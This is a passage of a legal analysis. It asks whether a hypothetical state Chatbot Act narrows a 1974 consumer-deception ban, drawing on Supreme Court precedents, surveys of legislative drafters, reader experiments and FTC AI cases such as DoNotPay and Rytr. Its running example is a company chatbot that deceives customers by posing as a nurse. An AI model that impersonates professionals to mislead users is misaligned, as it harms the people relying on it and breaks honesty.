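Justice Brennan's dissent, which three other justices joined, is the best judicial statement of the vitamin company's argument. He reasoned that if the general law covered new organisms, breeders could have patented their plants without any new act. He refused to assume that Congress had engaged in "idle exercises or mere correction of the public record". In response to Burger's history, he argued that if Congress had wanted only to solve the problem of written descriptions, it had no reason to limit the 1930 act to asexually reproduced plants. A Senate committee had also reported in 1970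 that "no protection is available" for plants that reproduce by seed. Brennan concluded from this that Congress had considered living things and chosen to protect only some of them.

Brennan's evidence about what legislators believed is hard to dismiss. Burger's better reply is that their beliefs did not change the wording of the law they left in force. Part of Brennan's dissent also applies better to patents than to consumer law. He started from the country's "deep-seated antipathy to monopolies", which is a reason to read a patent statute narrowly, and American courts have no similar reason to read a ban on deception that way.

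The government also argued that Congress had not foreseen genetic engineering, so judges should wait until it addressed the subject. AI companies could make a similar argument. Burger replied that Congress had used broad language in the patent statute "precisely because such inventions are often unforeseeable". He added that if Congress disliked the result, it could exclude engineered organisms or write a separate statute for them.

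The Court returned to the plant statutes in *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred* (2001). Pioneer held 17 patents on corn seed products under the general patent law and sold its seed on the condition that buyers use it only to grow grain and forage. J.E.M. resold the seed, and Pioneer sued. J.E.M. argued that the patents were invalid because the two plant statutes were the only source of federal protection for plants. Sun (2003), in *Ag Supply, Inc. v. Pioneer Hi-Bred Int'l, Inc*, sets out six arguments J.E.M. made for this position. The Court rejected all six by a vote of 6 to 2. Justice O'Connor did not take part.

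Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, conceded more about the history than Burger had. He accepted that Congress may well have believed in 1930 that the general law did not cover plants, but he held that this belief reflected the patent practice and plant science of the time. It did not bind a later court reading a statute that Congress had designed for new inventions. On that reasoning, a judge could accept that the legislators who passed the Chatbot Act thought the 1974 statute did not cover chatbots, and still hold that it did.

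Thomas also had to explain how the statutes could coexist. A patent under the general law is harder to get than a certificate under the 1970 act, because the applicant must show that the plant is useful and not obvious, and must describe it more fully. The patent also gives its owner more protection, since the 1970 act lets farmers save seed for replanting and researchers use protected varieties. A breeder who can't meet the stricter test still needs the 1970 act. Sun reports that breeders had obtained more than 5,000 certificates under that act, compared with roughly 1,800 general patents on plants.

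*J.E.M AG Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred International, Inc* (2001), a commentary by the US patent official Robert Stoll for UPOV, the international body on plant variety protection, stresses that neither plant statute is expressly exclusive. It adds that the Patent Office later granted general patents on plants for at least 16 years without objection from Congress, and that a 1999 amendment to the patent laws recognized these patents.

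Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Stevens, thought the overlap did destroy the special statutes. The 1930 act requires a breeder to have reproduced the plant asexually, and the general law doesn't, so a breeder who failed that condition could apply for a general patent instead. Seed companies would also choose general patents to escape the exemption for farmers. Sun answers that the exemption still protects farmers who buy varieties too ordinary for a general patent, but concedes that the ruling was a "substantial blow" to farmers' interests. Breyer lost the legal argument, but he had identified a real problem. When a general law applies alongside a special one, a powerful party can use the general law to avoid a compromise that the legislature put into the special one.

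### Tobacco and greenhouse gases

Unlike J.E.M., the tobacco companies won their case. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that nicotine was a "drug" and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It relied on the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which defines drugs to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Its new rules forbade sales to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising, including billboards within 1,000 feet of a school. Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that the FDA had no power over tobacco as companies customarily sold it.

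Justice O'Connor was willing to assume that cigarettes could fit the definition of a drug or device. The obstacle was that the FDA would then have had to ban them. The 1938 act required the agency to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and O'Connor concluded that no directions on a packet could make cigarettes safe for their intended use.

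Congress had instead chosen to regulate tobacco while keeping it on sale, passing six statutes over several decades that, for example, required warnings on packets. During those decades the FDA repeatedly told Congress that the agency had no authority over tobacco, and Congress wrote the statutes on that understanding. O'Connor observed that a later act can affect the meaning of an earlier one, particularly where Congress has "spoken subsequently and more specifically to the topic at hand". The vitamin company would quote that sentence, but it would have more trouble finding a counterpart to the ban or to the FDA's statements that it lacked authority.

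Breyer dissented here too, and the majority opinion records the dissenters' argument that the FDA could have chosen a milder remedy than a ban. Had O'Connor agreed, much of the conflict between the old act and the new ones would have disappeared. Congress did not give the FDA express authority over tobacco until 2009, according to *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, an entry in the Tobacco Control Laws legal database.

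O'Connor also doubted that Congress would leave a decision of such "economic and political magnitude" to an agency so indirectly. The Supreme Court later developed that doubt into the *major questions doctrine*, which it named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under this doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims vast new power. An agency that tried to license all AI models under a decades-old statute would face the doctrine whether or not Congress had passed any AI law. A state attorney general who sues one company over a chatbot that posed as a nurse is claiming much less power.

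The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later tried to use the tobacco ruling to show that it had no power to limit greenhouse gas emissions from new cars. A group of private organizations had asked for such limits, and the agency refused in 2003, partly on this ground. Massachusetts and others challenged the refusal in court. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new vehicles that endangers public health or welfare. The EPA argued that Congress had signaled that it did not want regulation by passing later statutes that called for climate research and international cooperation but set no binding limits on emissions.

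In 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The justices split 5 to 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's First Climate Change Decision*. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, found the definition of "air pollutant" unambiguous and saw no difficulty in a government both studying and regulating a problem. He wrote that later Congresses' failure to pass emissions limits did not show what earlier ones had meant in 1970 and 1977, and he quoted the warning in *Price* on that point.

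In a footnote to the opinion, Stevens addressed an argument even closer to the vitamin company's. The EPA had argued that because Congress later dealt with damage to the ozone layer in a separate provision, greenhouse gases could not be air pollutants under the general definition. Stevens called the argument "roundabout" and said the majority was "puzzled" by it. An AI company would be making the same kind of argument if it claimed that a statute on chatbots shows that general consumer law doesn't cover AI voices on the telephone.

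Stevens gave two reasons why the tobacco case was different. First, the Clean Air Act would not force the EPA to ban cars, since it requires the agency to consider cost and allow time for the necessary technology. Second, the EPA had never disclaimed authority over greenhouse gases before the refusal that led to the lawsuit. It had affirmed that authority in 1998, so Congress had no earlier disclaimer to rely on.

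### Data security and *FTC v. Wyndham*

The dispute most like the vitamin company's involved a consumer protection statute, a technology its drafters had not imagined, and later laws that covered parts of the same field. Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission Act has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". When Congress wrote the original act in 1914, it considered listing the forbidden practices but decided against it. A Senate committee thought that even if the law named 20 of them, "it would be quite possible to invent others". In 1994 Congress barred the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from calling a practice unfair unless it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

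None of this wording mentions computers, but in 2005 the FTC began bringing cases against companies that failed to protect customers' data from hackers. Most of the companies settled, and no appeals court ruled on the agency's authority until the hotel company Wyndham contested it.

The opinion, which *CLE Materials for Confronting the Emerging Cyber Threat* (2016) reprints, lists the FTC's allegations. Wyndham let its branded hotels store payment card details in readable text. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the system's developer. Hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009. After the first attack, Wyndham did not watch for the same malicious software, and in the second, the hackers had access for about two months before customers complained of fraudulent charges. In all, they took card information from more than 619,000 customers,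 which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued in 2012 and called the lax security an unfair practice.

In *FTC v. Wyndham*, a federal district court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case, and the Third Circuit (2015) affirmed on August 24, 2015. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) reported that the three-judge panel was unanimous.

Wyndham first argued that the word "unfair" did not apply. If the FTC could police data security, it said, the agency could also regulate the locks on hotel doors or sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels. Judge Ambro called the argument "alarmist" and replied that a supermarket that left so many peels on the floor that 619,000 customers fell would hardly deserve immunity.

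The company's next argument was the negative implication. It cited three later laws:

- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 ordered the FTC to write rules for children's websites.
- The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 told it to set standards for how financial institutions protect customers' information.
- A 2003 amendment to the Fair Credit Reporting Act directed it and other agencies to write rules on the disposal of consumer data.

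Wyndham said these grants of power would be "inexplicable" if the FTC already had general authority over data security.

Ambro found that each law gave the FTC something it had lacked. All three required the agency to write rules, whereas its general power let it choose whether to act. The credit reporting law also applied to violators outside the FTC Act's usual jurisdiction. The financial law let the FTC set standards against intrusions that "could" cause substantial harm or inconvenience, which is easier to satisfy than the 1994 test for unfairness. The children's law let the agency use ordinary rulemaking procedures instead of the slower ones it must usually follow.

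The attorney general could defend her use of the 1974 statute in the same way. Under that statute, she may have to show that the bot's claim to be a nurse was likely to mislead customers. Under the Chatbot Act, she might need to show only that the bot made the claim. A legislature has good reason to make a case easier to prove, even if the state could already bring it.

Wyndham relied on *Brown & Williamson*, but Ambro found the inference in that case "far stronger", because the FDA had disclaimed authority over tobacco for decades and because that authority would have led to a ban that contradicted the later statutes. Wyndham claimed only that Congress had no reason to pass the privacy laws if the FTC already had general power over data security, not that the laws contradicted that power. Ambro's answer makes an argument from redundancy alone hard to win, because a judge can nearly always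 find some way in which a newer law goes further than the older one.

The district court had distinguished the tobacco case for similar reasons. According to EPIC, a privacy group that supported the FTC in the appeal, the court concluded that Congress intended its data security laws "to complement—not preclude" the agency's authority. The court also found that the FTC, unlike the FDA, had never taken a "plain and resolute position" against its own jurisdiction.

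The hotel company quoted four statements to argue that the FTC had repeatedly asked Congress for the authority it now claimed to have. Ambro found that in two of them, from 2011, FTC officials had told Congress that the general law already covered some failures of data security. In the other two, from 1998 and 2000, the agency had acknowledged only that it could not make companies adopt "fair information practice policies". Those policies went well beyond security. They would have required companies to tell consumers what data they collected, let consumers decide how it was used, and let them correct mistakes. The FTC could not call a company's failure to adopt them unfair when the company had merely collected data and injured nobody.

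Officials who ask for new AI laws can learn from that distinction. If an attorney general tells legislators that she can't make companies test their chatbots before release, she hasn't conceded anything about her power to act against companies whose chatbots mislead users.

Wyndham also cited data security bills that Congress had considered and not passed. Ambro dismissed them in a footnote, quoting the Supreme Court's description of such proposals as "particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. Many state AI bills die in committee, and this part of the ruling can help answer the argument that their failure shows existing law does not cover AI.

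The panel separately considered whether Wyndham had fair notice that its security might violate the old law, even if that law applied. The court held that a civil statute regulating business requires much less notice than a criminal one. Notice was sufficient if a company could reasonably foresee a court applying the statute to conduct like its own. The FTC had published advice on data security and complaints against other companies, and Wyndham had particular reason to worry after the first break-in. The vitamin company could also raise a fair notice defense. If its chatbot had done something subtler than pose as a nurse, that defense might have a better chance than the negative implication argument.

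*Wyndham* is a limited precedent. The panel ruled before trial, on facts it had to assume were true, and referred to the FTC's authority over "some" cybersecurity issues. Its reading of the FTC Act binds federal courts only in the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed without deciding that poor data security could be unfair, but threw out the FTC's order as too vague to enforce.

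### A limited remedy and an unamended sibling

In two other cases, the Supreme Court's inferences from later legislation hurt the party relying on the older law. Neither case was about whether the older law covered the defendant's conduct.

*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) concerned payday loans. The FTC had shown that a lender deceived borrowers about what they would owe, and a district court ordered him and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The order rested on a 1973 provision that lets the FTC ask a court for a "permanent injunction" against deceptive practices. The provision doesn't mention money, but lower courts had for decades read it to allow refunds. In 1975 Congress added a provision that explicitly allows refunds under certain conditions. In a case like this one, the FTC would first have to complete its own administrative proceeding, then sue within a time limit and prove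 that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

The Court ruled unanimously against the FTC. The 1973 provision authorized injunctions, which normally stop future conduct, so its text was a weak basis for refunds. Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, added that Congress was unlikely to have imposed the conditions in 1975 if the FTC could already get the same money without them. The lender's deception was still illegal, but the FTC had lost one way to make him pay refunds.

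The 1975 provision contained savings clauses that preserved the FTC's other powers, but Breyer held that they did not help the agency. A clause that preserves existing powers doesn't show which powers existed. The same would be true of a savings clause in an AI statute.

*Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) involved two discrimination statutes with similar wording. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, sex and certain other characteristics, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 uses the same phrase for age. In 1989 the Supreme Court made Title VII cases easier for some workers by ruling that, once a worker showed that a forbidden motive had played a part in a decision, the employer had to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. In 1991 Congress went further and amended Title VII so that a worker could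 establish a violation by showing that a protected characteristic was "a motivating factor". Congress amended parts of the age statute at the same time but did not add those words to it.

Jack Gross, an insurance company employee in his fifties, sued under the age discrimination statute after his employer reassigned him, and won at trial. An appeals court found the jury instructions faulty and ordered a new trial. Gross appealed to the Supreme Court, which voted 5 to 4 to adopt a rule even less favorable to him. Justice Thomas reasoned that when Congress amends one statute and not a similar one, courts should presume it did so on purpose. He also read "because of" in its ordinary sense. A worker suing over age therefore has to prove that the employer would not have made the decision but for age, and the burden of proof never shifts to the employer.

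Stevens, in dissent, would have kept the 1989 rule for age cases because Congress had not changed it there. The majority's result was harsher than the omission required. Even if Congress deliberately withheld the 1991 improvement from older workers, it doesn't follow that they should lose protection they might have had before 1991. The Court had been more cautious four years earlier in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a disparate-impact case, where it held that because the 1991 changes applied only to Title VII, its earlier and less generous reading of the same words still governed age claims.

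### What separates the rulings

The table lists the circumstances that could explain why courts accepted the inference in some cases and rejected it in others.

| Case and vote | Inference | Did the laws conflict? | Had the agency disclaimed the power? | Subject of the dispute | Sibling statute left unamended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chakrabarty* (1980), 5–4 | Rejected | No | Not for bacteria, though it had long refused plants | Coverage | No |
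| *J.E.M.* (2001), 6–2 | Rejected | No, though the dissent disagreed | No, it had granted the patents | Coverage | No |
| *Massachusetts* (2007), 5–4 | Rejected | No | Not before the disputed refusal | Coverage | No |
| *Wyndham* (2015), 3–0 | Rejected | No | No | Coverage | No |
| *Brown & Williamson* (2000), 5–4 | Accepted | Yes, the old law would have required a ban | Yes, for decades | Coverage | No |
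| *AMG* (2021), 9–0 | Accepted | The older provision would have let the FTC avoid the later conditions | No, it had long used the remedy | Remedy | No |
| *Gross* (2009), 5–4 | Accepted | No | Not relevant, since a worker sued | Standard of proof | Yes |

Whether the laws conflicted matches the result in all five disputes about coverage, but judges disagree about what counts as a conflict. In *J.E.M.*, Breyer thought that general patents on plants would nullify the conditions in the plant statutes, while six of his colleagues thought the laws could coexist. He made a similar argument in *AMG* and won all nine votes, again objecting to a broad reading of one provision that would let someone avoid the conditions in another.

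One way to reconcile those two cases is to ask whether anyone would still use the later law. A breeder with a useful but obvious new variety can't get a general patent and still needs the 1970 act. The FTC would seldom have met the conditions of the 1975 provision if it could have gotten the same money more easily under the 1973 provision. In *Wyndham*, the later laws made the FTC's work easier in some respects, so the agency had reason to use them alongside its general power.

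It is less clear how much an agency's disclaimers matter by themselves. Only the tobacco case had a long, consistent record of them, and it also involved the threat of a ban. O'Connor relied on both, so the ruling doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone. In *AMG*, the FTC had consistently claimed the power at issue and still lost.

The division between coverage and remedy also fits most of the results. Courts rejected the inference in four of the five coverage disputes and accepted it in the other two cases. But two cases are weak evidence for a rule, and the wording of the older laws may also explain the results. In *Chakrabarty* and *Massachusetts*, the majorities emphasized that Congress had written "any". In *AMG* and *Gross*, the justices thought the older text favored the defendant before they considered the later legislation. *Brown & Williamson* is the only one of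 the seven cases in which the Court was willing to assume that the older words applied and then let later statutes override them.

The vitamin company would therefore have a weak case that the 1974 statute does not cover chatbots. The statute applies to "any person", enforcing it does not require banning chatbots, and a company can obey both laws. For a case more like the tobacco companies', it would need a record of officials telling legislators that they had no power over chatbots, and something in the Chatbot Act that enforcing the 1974 statute would frustrate.

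A company might have a stronger argument about remedies. Suppose the Chatbot Act gives a company 60 days to correct a violation before the state may sue, and caps the penalty at $1,000. Suppose also that the 1974 statute allows injunctions and does not mention refunds, though the state's courts have long ordered them. The company could cite *AMG* and argue that the legislature would not have included the waiting period and the cap if the attorney general could demand refunds immediately under the older law. That argument is much weaker if the 1974 statute expressly provides for refunds, as many consumer statutes do.

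Legislatures that amend old laws to mention AI also risk creating the problem in *Gross*. The invented state might have identically worded discrimination statutes for employment, housing and lending, and add "including by means of AI" only to the employment statute. A landlord who rejects tenants with screening software could then argue that the legislature left the housing statute alone on purpose. The argument would be stronger if the legislature had amended other parts of the housing statute in the same session, as Congress did with the age statute in 1991.

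A tenant could answer that the 1991 Congress gave workers a new and easier way to prove a violation of Title VII but not of the age statute. If the added words about AI only restate what the employment statute already meant, leaving them out of the housing statute does not reduce tenants' protection. She would still have to litigate the point unless the legislature added the same words to all three statutes or provided that the change to the employment statute implies nothing about the other two.

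## What surveys of legislative drafters and tests with ordinary readers show

The vitamin company's argument works only if legislators avoid passing rules that duplicate existing law. Justice Brennan relied on the same assumption in *Chakrabarty*, and judges often make it without checking how statutes are written. Researchers have since surveyed drafters of federal bills and tested how lawyers and members of the public read short legal texts. The drafters' answers undercut the assumption, but the readers' answers are harder to apply to the vitamin company because the researchers did not ask them about a new law passed alongside an old one.

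### What congressional staff said about redundancy

In 2011 and 2012, Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 congressional staff members who worked on drafting legislation, and they reported the results in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). Most were committee lawyers, and 28 came from the nonpartisan offices that draft bills for the House and Senate. Democrats and Republicans were nearly equal in number, as were House and Senate staff. Everyone answered the same 171 questions aloud, and together they added more than 4,000 comments.

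Several questions dealt with *canons*, the rules of thumb that judges use to read unclear statutes. The most relevant canon here is the *rule against superfluities*, which assumes that no words in a statute are redundant. If two terms overlap, a judge looks for a separate meaning for each. 62% of the drafters knew this rule by name, but many did not follow it when drafting. When the interviewers described the idea behind the rule, 18% said it rarely applies and 45% said it only sometimes does.

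Some drafters repeated themselves to be safe, "because you just want to be sure you hit it". Others did it to satisfy people outside the drafting room. A phrase might be in a statute because "someone had to see their phrase in the bill to get it passed". For example, the drafters of one statute had to add the word "hospitals" to satisfy interested groups, even though the statute already covered "medical service providers", which included hospitals.

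Gluck and Bressman point out that a judge who assumes no word in that statute is redundant might conclude that "medical service provider" does not include a hospital. Hospitals would then fall outside any other section that mentions only medical service providers, even though the drafters had added the word "hospital" to make sure the statute covered them.

The vitamin company wants a judge to make the same mistake about chatbots. A legislator might vote for a Chatbot Act because constituents keep asking what the state is doing about chatbots, without believing that the 1974 ban did not cover them.

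The 137 respondents volunteered from a population of roughly 650 committee and drafting-office lawyers. They were somewhat older than a comparison group and had attended higher-ranked law schools, though the data on both points were incomplete. This self-selection probably makes the result on redundancy more convincing. People who volunteer for a long interview about canons are likely to know and care about them more than their colleagues do, so if even they write redundant text, their colleagues probably do too.

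"Sometimes" is still a weak answer, and more than a third of respondents gave neither of the two skeptical answers. The survey shows that a judge can't assume an overlap was an accident or a sign of a gap, but not that the overlap in any particular statute was deliberate.

### Why judges might keep the rule anyway

Drafters' habits do not bind courts. Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner, whom Gluck and Bressman quote, rejected the objection that the rule against superfluities doesn't match political reality. In their view, judges who ignore sloppily inserted words encourage more sloppy drafting, and legislators who can't spot useless words should hire "eagle-eyed editors". Someone could similarly defend the presumption that amendments have real effect as a way to make legislatures draft carefully, even if it doesn't accurately describe how they draft.

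The interviews give that defense mixed support. Congressional drafters already know that courts apply the rule against superfluities, and they disregard it when a lobbyist or a senator wants a particular word. But an overwhelming number of respondents said that they would treat the canons differently if courts applied them more predictably. Gluck and Bressman imagine a committee lawyer explaining to a lobbyist that a redundant "hospital" would do more harm than good in court. Even if that explanation worked, it would improve only future statutes. A judge who applied the rule strictly to the Chatbot Act would harm the customers whom the company deceived in 2025, who had no part in drafting the Act.

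Some Supreme Court justices have accepted that Congress may repeat itself on purpose. Dissenting in *Corley v. United States* (2009), Justice Alito argued that Congress could have seen "some practical value in the redundancy". Justice Souter had made a similar point in a 2001 dissent, attributing repeated language to an abundance of caution. Gluck and Bressman had seen no case in which the Court acknowledged the political reason for repetition, which is that someone influential wanted to see a word in the bill. *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) mentions a proposal by the law professors Ethan Leib and James Brudney for a "belt-and-suspenders canon", under which judges would presume that Congress often repeats itself on purpose.

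### Whether leaving something out excludes it

The drafters' answers were more favorable to the vitamin company on a second canon, *expressio unius*. Under this canon, a statute that names some things excludes those it does not name. About a third of the congressional staff said that this always or often applies, and another 5% said that a list is exclusive unless the text indicates otherwise. Most of the others said that when they wanted a list to stay open, they signaled it with a word such as "including" or a catch-all term at the end. Only 10% said that lists are usually presumed not to be exclusive.

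These answers suggest that a drafter who writes a bare list usually means it to be complete. That would matter if a consumer statute applied only to "newspapers, radio and television", but the 1974 ban has no list of media that chatbots could have been left off. If the legislature later adds "including by means of AI", it uses "including", the word drafters say they use to mark an example.

Ordinary readers may miss that signal. Tobia and colleagues recruited 4,500 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation, and analyzed answers from 4,430. Participants read short rules and chose between possible meanings. The researchers presented the rules to one group as laws and to another as a company's rules for its employees. A third group read rules with invented words in place of some English ones.

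Researchers asked people whether a rule against entering restaurants "with dogs or cats" also kept out a man with a pet rabbit. Of those who read it as a law, 52% said it prohibited nothing else, compared with 36% of those who read it as a company rule. The main analysis used only the first question each person answered, so each percentage probably rests on fewer than 70 people. With a sample that small, the 52% could easily be 42% or 62% in the wider population. The result is enough to reject the idea that everyone reads an omission as an exclusion, but it doesn't establish whether most people read laws that way.

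Another item tested the drafters' signal with a definition saying that "motor vehicle" "shall include" cars, trucks, wagons and motorcycles. Under lawyers' canons, "include" introduces an incomplete list, but readers of the legal version tended to treat the list as complete. A definition of one noun is different from a ban on deception "including by means of AI", so the item doesn't show how people would read the amended ban. The result still gives legislatures a reason to write "including but not limited to", or to say outright that the ban covers every means of deception.

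Tobia and colleagues repeated the legal questions with 122 law students starting a course on legislation. They report that the students, unlike the public, accepted the inference from omission, though they mark that result as unclear in their summary table.

A newer and larger experiment explains some of the disagreement. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, took 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow a text's plain meaning, and put them to 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 laypeople. In ten of the disputes, the judge had treated an omission as an exclusion. In a Virginia case, for instance, the question was whether a law against letting "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land also applied to a turkey. Across those ten disputes, about 82% of laypeople and 84% of lawyers agreed with the judge.

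Martínez also tested ten disputes in which judges had refused to draw that inference, and on average most readers agreed with those judges too. One dispute, from a federal sentencing case, involved a rule that counted earlier sentences, "including misdemeanor sentences where imprisonment was not imposed". Someone could argue that the rule therefore left out misdemeanor sentences where a court *had* imposed imprisonment. That argument is very similar to the vitamin company's, because both treat a phrase that extends a rule to a doubtful case as if it excluded clear cases.

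Readers therefore seem to decide from context whether an omission means anything. A turkey's absence from a list of six farm animals is more noticeable than a rabbit's absence from a list of two pets. The kind of rule may also matter. Tobia and colleagues give the example of a mother telling her daughter she may have a cookie and a scoop of ice cream, and this plainly doesn't permit a candy bar. If the mother instead tells her not to "hit, kick, or bite" her brother, the daughter can't conclude that pinching is allowed. The 1974 ban and the Chatbot Act both forbid conduct, so they are more like the instruction about hitting. When a legislature adds one more forbidden act, a reader has little reason to think that similar acts were permitted before.

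Martínez's high rates of agreement come from disputes in which a judge had already found the inference persuasive, so they don't measure how often people draw it from statutes in general. He also counted references to plain meaning, dictionaries and several canons, including *expressio unius*, in more than two million published opinions, but had no category for arguments from a statute's amendment history. Tobia and colleagues cite a count by the law professor Anita Krishnakumar, who found that the Supreme Court relied on text and plain meaning in half of its majority opinions from 2005 to 2017. That figure shows why the views of ordinary readers matter to judges, but not how often judges treat a later amendment as evidence of what the earlier text meant.

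### From one statute to a second one

The rabbit and turkey examples each involved a single rule. The vitamin company's inference involves two, because it uses a 2026 act to limit a 1974 one. Neither experiment tested that inference, on AI laws or any others. Tobia and colleagues say they did not assess the rule against superfluities, and Martínez did not test it either. A direct test would show all participants the 1974 ban, show half of them the Chatbot Act as well, and ask whether the company broke the law in 2025. If the half shown both acts answered "no" more often, the new act would have made readers less likely to apply the old one, though a court might read the two differently.

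The congressional interviews are somewhat more relevant, because Gluck and Bressman asked whether drafters coordinate one statute with another. More than 93% said a term should have the same meaning throughout an act. Only 9% said drafters often or always intend a term to have the same meaning across statutes on unrelated subjects. Respondents described committees as "islands" that write their own parts of a law with little communication, and 74% thought bills combining many subjects were less consistent than bills on one subject. In the second part of the study, published in 2014, they describe how staffing, the structure of Congress and the legislative process shape the details of statutes.

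If drafters don't always align their vocabulary with the rest of the code, they may not check for every overlap either. But the 1974 ban on deceptive practices and the Chatbot Act deal with related subjects, so the Act's drafters would have more reason to compare them. One respondent said that drafters do ask, "how does this legislation interact with existing code?" The company could quote that answer, but it would still need evidence that the Act's drafters asked this question and decided that the ban did not cover chatbots.

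Even that evidence would be about staff. Most respondents said that elected members deal with policy and leave the wording to others, so many legislators who voted for the Chatbot Act may never have thought about the older statute. Manning (2015) concludes that the survey, though illuminating, does not overcome longstanding doubts that a legislature has a shared intention judges can discover. His objection weakens the interviews as proof of what Congress meant, but like the warning in *Price*, it also counts against the vitamin company.

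State drafters may also work differently from the congressional staff whom Gluck and Bressman interviewed. Most state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, which should reduce the inconsistency that respondents blamed on sprawling federal bills. Many states also send bills through a central drafting office, whose lawyers may be better placed to notice when a bill overlaps with existing law. Even with these practices, a sponsor or an interest group might still want a law that mentions chatbots by name.

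Gluck and Bressman considered whether judges should investigate why a legislature added particular words, but worried about whether courts could do this well and at reasonable cost. The inquiry might be manageable in a dispute over a recent AI statute, because committee analyses, hearing testimony and earlier drafts could show who asked for the chatbot provision and why. If a consumer group had asked for a rule that companies could not misunderstand, the judge would have an ordinary explanation for the provision's overlap with existing law, and the company would need other evidence to show that the old law had a gap.

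## How regulators have applied existing consumer law to AI

A judge deciding whether an older law has a gap can also consider how officials enforced it before the new act passed. The tobacco companies won *Brown & Williamson* partly because the FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco. By contrast, before most legislatures had passed any AI law, American consumer protection officials were already saying that older statutes cover AI, and they have since sued companies on that basis.

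### "No AI exemption"

On April 25, 2023, the heads of four federal enforcement bodies issued a joint statement on automated systems. *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* says that existing legal authorities apply to these systems "just as they apply to other practices". The signers were Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, Charlotte Burrows of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In an FTC press release, Khan said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

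Khan named no statute in her remark, but she went on to promise action against "unfair or deceptive practices or unfair methods of competition", which closely follows Section 5 of the FTC Act, the provision at issue in *Wyndham*. The joint statement cites a court filing in which the Justice Department argued that the Fair Housing Act applies to software that screens tenants, and an EEOC document on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. Lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, and the statement also cites CFPB advice that they can't excuse themselves from this by saying that their technology is too complex, opaque or new.

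None of this binds a court. According to a note at its end, the joint statement is for information only, is not final agency action and "is not enforceable". In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. That changed little for the joint statement, which was unlikely to receive *Chevron* deference anyway because it is only informational. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, depending on its reasoning and consistency. In the joint statement, the agencies mostly assert that the laws apply and give little reasoning. As for consistency, the CFPB's website now files *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement* under archived content that "may be outdated". A defendant would certainly point to that label, although it does not mean that lending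 law has stopped covering algorithms.

### Operation AI Comply and the robot lawyer

The FTC announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers who allegedly promised that AI-powered online stores would earn their buyers a steady income. The other two were against DoNotPay and Rytr.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, the company never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of the answers. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC called these claims deceptive under Section 5. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. It agreed to pay $193,000, to warn past subscribers about the service's limits,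 and to stop claiming that the service could replace a professional unless it had evidence. All five commissioners, Democrats and Republicans, voted to bring the case. The agency finalized the order in February 2025, after the Republican Andrew Ferguson had replaced Khan as chair.

The deception in the DoNotPay case, which involved a bot that passed for a lawyer, was in advertisements that people at the company wrote. Most of the FTC's other AI cases also concerned advertising. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, describes them as cases about deceptive marketing claims, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) says that the agency's earlier AI work largely concerned claims about what the products could do. The same law prohibits a seller from exaggerating what a vacuum cleaner can do, and it applies without a special statute on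 vacuum cleaners. These cases give the attorney general less help with the harder part of her suit over the bot that passed for a nurse, because there the bot itself generated the false statement.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews. The FTC alleged that a user could type in a few words and get back a review full of details the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. The commission split 3 to 2. Its final order, issued in December 2024, barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

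A year later the FTC, now under Ferguson, reopened the case and set the order aside. It was acting on President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review earlier orders that burdened AI innovation. The commission concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, because a tool that drafts reviews has honest uses and the complaint had relied on what dishonest customers might do with it.

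Ferguson's votes contradict any claim by a defendant that the reversal was a federal admission that the FTC Act doesn't reach generative AI. He dissented in *Rytr* but voted for the other four cases in Operation AI Comply. He disagreed with Khan about when a toolmaker answers for its customers' misuse, a question that could also arise with a tool that doesn't use AI, such as a photocopier. His position would not help the vitamin company, because its own bot gave customers false information.

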